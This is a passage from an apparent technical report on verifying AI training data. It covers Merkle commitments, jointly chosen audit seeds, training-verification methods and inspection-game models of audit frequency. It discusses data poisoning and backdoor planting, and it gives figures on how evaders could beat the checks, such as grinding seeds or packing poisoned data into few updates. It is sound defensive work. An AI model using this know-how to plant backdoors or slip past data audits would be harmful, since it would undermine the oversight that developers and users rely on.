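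A supplier usually commits to a large dataset with a Merkle tree. A program hashes every row, then hashes the resulting codes in pairs until only one code, the root, remains. A million rows take 20 rounds of pairing. The supplier publishes the root before the auditor draws a sample. When the auditor asks for a row, the supplier sends it with 20 codes from the tree, and the auditor uses them to recompute the root and check that it matches the published one.

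*Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) describes a system that computes such a root from a list of document IDs. If the IDs are only names, a supplier could change a document without changing its ID or the root. An auditor should make sure that the commitment covers the text of the rows.

Someone must also choose the random seed, the number from which a program generates the sample. A supplier who controls the seed can try different ones until the sample is clean, and for fault A one seed in twenty would do. Deriving the seed from the dataset's own root does not solve this, because every harmless edit to the data produces a new root and therefore a new sample. But if the auditor chooses the seed alone, outsiders have to trust that the auditor did not pick a convenient sample. The two sides can choose it together:

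1. The supplier publishes the dataset's root and the hash of a secret random number.
2. The auditor publishes a random number.
3. The supplier reveals its secret number, and the auditor checks it against the published hash.
4. A program computes the seed from both numbers.

Each side fixes its number without knowing the other's, so neither can steer the result. If the supplier refuses to reveal its number, the auditor should treat the audit as failed. Once the seed is known, the sample no longer has to be secret, because the auditor could detect any change to the data.

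### Proving that a model was trained on the audited data

A developer could commit to a clean dataset, pass the audit, and then train on something else. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, proposed ways to check for this. The developer gives a verifier the data, the training code and checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. The verifier then makes three main checks:

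- The random seed for training must come from a hash of the whole dataset. It determines the model's starting weights and the order of the data. Changing even one bit of the data gives a different order, so a developer can't feasibly find a second dataset that fits the same checkpoints.
- Models briefly predict the data they have just trained on unusually well. The verifier tests whether each checkpoint shows this effect for the rows that supposedly came just before it.
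- The verifier repeats a few suspicious stretches of training and compares the resulting weights with the reported ones.

With 1% of the rows tested, the first two checks use about 1.3% as much computing as the original training. Choi and colleagues tried the method on a small GPT-2 model trained on about 8.8 billion tokens. Repeating a stretch of training revealed undeclared program code equal to 5% of that stretch's data. But the method can miss a modest amount of data added to a few stretches, so Choi and colleagues say it can't yet detect planted backdoors. This gap is serious for a data auditor because Souly and colleagues needed only 250 documents to plant a backdoor.

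*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) reduces this gap with a system that records every update to the model during training. Each record contains short fingerprints of the weights before and after the update and of the data used. The records form a chain that the developer can't alter later without breaking it. The system also repeats a random 1% of the updates to check that the recorded data produced the recorded change. On models of 100 million to 2 billion parameters, it detected undeclared data that the earlier method missed. In the main test, training took at most 1.19 times as long with the system as without it.

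Those tests spread the undeclared data evenly over the run. If repeating an update is the only way to catch the extra data in it, the chance of missing all k altered updates is 0.99ᵏ. The system would then have a 92% chance of detecting the poisoning if 250 poisoned documents were spread over 250 updates, but only a 22% chance if they were packed into 25. Repeating more updates would raise both figures but take more computation. The system also relies on software that the developer runs but is assumed to be unable to tamper with.

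The records also let a verifier confirm that a particular text was not used, which *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) had named as a task for future research. But a record is not enough by itself. The system in *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* keeps a similar ledger, and its checks show only that the ledger is intact and consistent, not that the training happened as described.

Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the verifier confidential data and weights. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it, could avoid this. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a system called ZkAudit, in which the developer commits to a dataset and a model and proves that training on the dataset produced the model. An auditor can later request a calculation on the committed data and receive the result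 with a proof that it is correct. In principle, an auditor could count product verdicts this way without seeing a review. But these methods are still slow. Liu and Sharma cite one that takes up to a second per update for a model of only 10 million parameters.

The proof should cover everything that goes into training, not just the batch one supplier delivered. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński et al., 2026) found that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a hidden backdoor once a developer mixes it with clean data.

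### How often to audit

When audits are expensive, an auditor may not be able to check every delivery. Game theorists use inspection games to study how often to inspect someone who would break the rules if nobody checked. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) sets out the basic version, in which both sides act at random in equilibrium. This is because the supplier would cheat if the auditor never checked, but would behave if the auditor always checked, making the checks a waste of money.

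Suppose a supplier gains b from an undetected fault and loses F if caught. An audit costs c and detects the fault with probability d, which saves the auditor a loss of H. The auditor must audit just often enough to make cheating unprofitable, and the supplier cheats just often enough to make auditing worth its cost:

audit rate = b / [d(b + F)], cheating rate = c / (dH).

The audit of a 260-billion-token corpus described earlier costs $31,000 and has a 95% chance of finding 250 poisoned documents. If b is $50,000, F is $950,000 and H is $1 million, the auditor checks 5.3% of deliveries and the supplier cheats in 3.3%. Doubling the penalty roughly halves the audit rate but leaves the cheating rate at 3.3%, because the auditor responds by checking less. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), which applies such games to AI oversight, calls this the "paradox of penalties". It adds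 that in laboratory experiments people respond to penalties more than the theory predicts. In the model, cheating falls only if audits become cheaper or more accurate, or if the loss they prevent is larger.

The auditor can do better by announcing an audit rate and keeping to it. At any rate slightly above 5.3%, this supplier would lose money by cheating, and the average cost would be about $1,650 per delivery. *Recursive Inspection Games* (2014) shows that an inspector who can commit this way gets compliance as long as inspections remain. A supplier who can count the inspections can cheat without risk after the last one, so an auditor should decide at random whether to audit each delivery instead of working through a fixed yearly quota.

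The auditor must also choose between a few thorough audits and many light ones. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that detection within each audit matters more than the length of the audit cycle. In its example, an auditor inspects 8 of a company's 20 controls and notices 80% of the deficiencies in them, so a given deficient control has a 32% chance of detection in one audit and 68.6% over three yearly audits.

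For deterrence, the opposite can hold when a dataset contains many faulty rows, because the first rows the auditor reads add more to the detection probability than later ones. In the example, the supplier is deterred once the overall chance of being caught exceeds 5%. The auditor can achieve this by thoroughly auditing 5.3% of deliveries, at about $1,630 per delivery on average, or by reading about 0.02% of every delivery, at about $530 per delivery. The light audits would still miss most planted faults.

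No audit rate can deter this supplier if the method finds the fault less than 5% of the time, as with traits that no reader can recognize. Audits also cannot deter a supplier who has nothing to lose, such as a person who anonymously plants documents on the public web.

The auditor may also need checking, since a firm that charges for reading 12,000 rows could read fewer. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* cites a result by Rahman that occasional staged violations can keep a monitor honest. A client could plant a few known faulty rows in a delivery, check whether the auditor reports them, and remove them before training.
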